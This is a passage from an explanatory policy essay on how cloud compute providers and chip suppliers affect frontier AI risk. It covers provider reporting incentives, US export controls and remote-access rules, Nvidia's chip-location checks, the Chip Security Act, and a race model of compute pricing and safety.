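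An investment can change which action costs the provider less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a run would earn the provider $100 million in profit. Refusing the run would cost it the full $100 million, while reporting it would cost $50 million on average, because the regulator stops the run half the time. Now suppose the provider also owns 10 percent of the lab, and a completed run would add $2 billion to the lab's value and so $200 million to the provider's stake.

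If the provider refuses, it still loses the $100 million, but the lab probably completes the run elsewhere and the stake gains value anyway, so the average cost rises only to $120 million. If the provider reports the run, it has an even chance of losing both the profit and the gain on its stake, so the average cost rises to $150 million. The investment therefore gives the provider a reason not to report, even though reporting removes more of the danger than refusing. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

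### What American law has adopted

The American government came close to making reports compulsory in 2024. That January, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were using American data centres to train AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared two months later, too late to inspire the proposal, but two of its authors had recommended customer checks in 2023. They wanted to extend the checks to American customers who used compute at frontier levels.

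The department does not appear to have finalised the rule, which rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would make it legally safer for providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to do so. One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report bad actors, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This suggests that some providers worry about the legal consequences of reporting a customer.

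The government has instead adopted rules to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened one of them. BIS had presumed that it would reject sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) says it will now review each case. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers, and require the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. The government has attached similar conditions to particular deals elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for certain Middle Eastern countries.

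In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are, need a licence to receive advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips abroad that it could not buy. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, which *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

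Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

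In the terms of the worked example, the rule lowers q, because a customer with a Chinese parent cannot simply move to a competitor when every data centre that wants new American chips faces the same restriction. The rule is also tractable, since it depends on the customer's identity and the amount of compute, both of which a provider can see. It may still leave a gap, because although data centres that share work as a single network count together, a customer could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected providers. The scattered chips would be much less useful for training one large model.

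The rule does not distinguish a careful Chinese lab from a reckless one, and it does not address American labs. That is reasonable for a national security measure, but the rule does little about the danger from a race among American companies. Earlier rules came slightly closer to addressing the purpose of a training run. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, issued in January 2025, would have required providers to treat a request to train certain advanced models for some foreign companies as a warning sign. The November rule formally rescinded most of it.

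Europe's AI Act places its main duties for frontier models on developers. European law does require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, as Heim and colleagues note, but these reports serve environmental policy. A regulator could use them to help find a large data centre, but it would not learn from them who is using it.

### Nvidia's checks on its own customers

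Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, recently restricted some of its customers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that newer companies that rent out AI chips outside the United States, known as "neoclouds", must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's chips so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

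It does so partly by measuring how long a server takes to reply to a signal, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is still near Singapore but not that the person using it is there, so location checks catch smuggling but not remote renting.

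Jamaica Observer's *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of Huang’s Congress grilling* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the announcement a day before lawmakers were due to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and after a scandal in which he briefly lost his job and which renewed doubts about whether its best chips were reaching China. Nvidia was not acting out of concern about any particular training run. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions documents that reveal $13.3 billion in contracts involving a single company, Megaspeed. A supplier with that much business at stake has little reason to look closely at its customers until the government imposes consequences for not doing so.

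Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, and lawmakers were negotiating in November over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also lets the department choose "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to move chips back before an inspector arrived. Rehman says she has no legal training, but surprise inspections are an obvious improvement.

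The dispute over this bill also shows how hard it is for lawmakers to learn what suppliers can do. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. But within three weeks Nvidia was requiring some customers to use a system that already covered more than 100,000 chips, which makes his account more credible than the association's doubts.

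### What compute prices do to a race

Planner models leave out compute providers because a planner who controls all AI development doesn't have to ask anyone to withhold chips. Most race models leave them out too, and assume how much compute each lab has. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is an exception, with labs buying compute at a price that a government or a powerful supplier can influence.

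Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety. With Xₚ spent on performance and Xₛ on safety, the lab achieves

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is the performance of a lab's AI, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent probability. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The crucial number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every lab.

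A higher price makes labs buy less compute, which reduces both performance and safety work. If a lab multiplies the compute it uses for each by c, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Using less compute therefore makes the lab safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues solved the race numerically and found the same threshold for identical labs.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is 1. If a lab halves both uses of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 1.5 and fall by 16 percent when θ is 0.5. Nobody knows θ for frontier models, so the advice to make compute more expensive fails the robustness test. Similarly, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting chips can increase the risk when there are few firms.

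The supplier could also give one lab a discount. If the discount is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured lab can put its extra compute into safety, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. But unless θ is fairly low, a modest discount can increase the danger, because the lab spends much of the extra compute on performance while its rivals are still close. Jensen and colleagues call a lab safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. They find that subsidising a lab typically helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more so.

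This result is uncomfortable for a provider that gives cheap compute to a lab it considers slightly more responsible than the others. Jensen and colleagues say cloud providers regularly offer special terms to particular AI companies, and give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. Such deals serve commercial aims. A discount large enough to end the race would raise other worries, such as how much power the winner would have, but the model measures only the risk of disaster.

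A government that subsidises compute could use the model to identify which facts it needs, above all whether safety becomes much harder as AI improves. No government or provider is known to have done so. The model is less useful for deciding whether to serve a particular customer, because it assumes that one decision maker sets every lab's price and that no competing provider could take a customer the first turns away.
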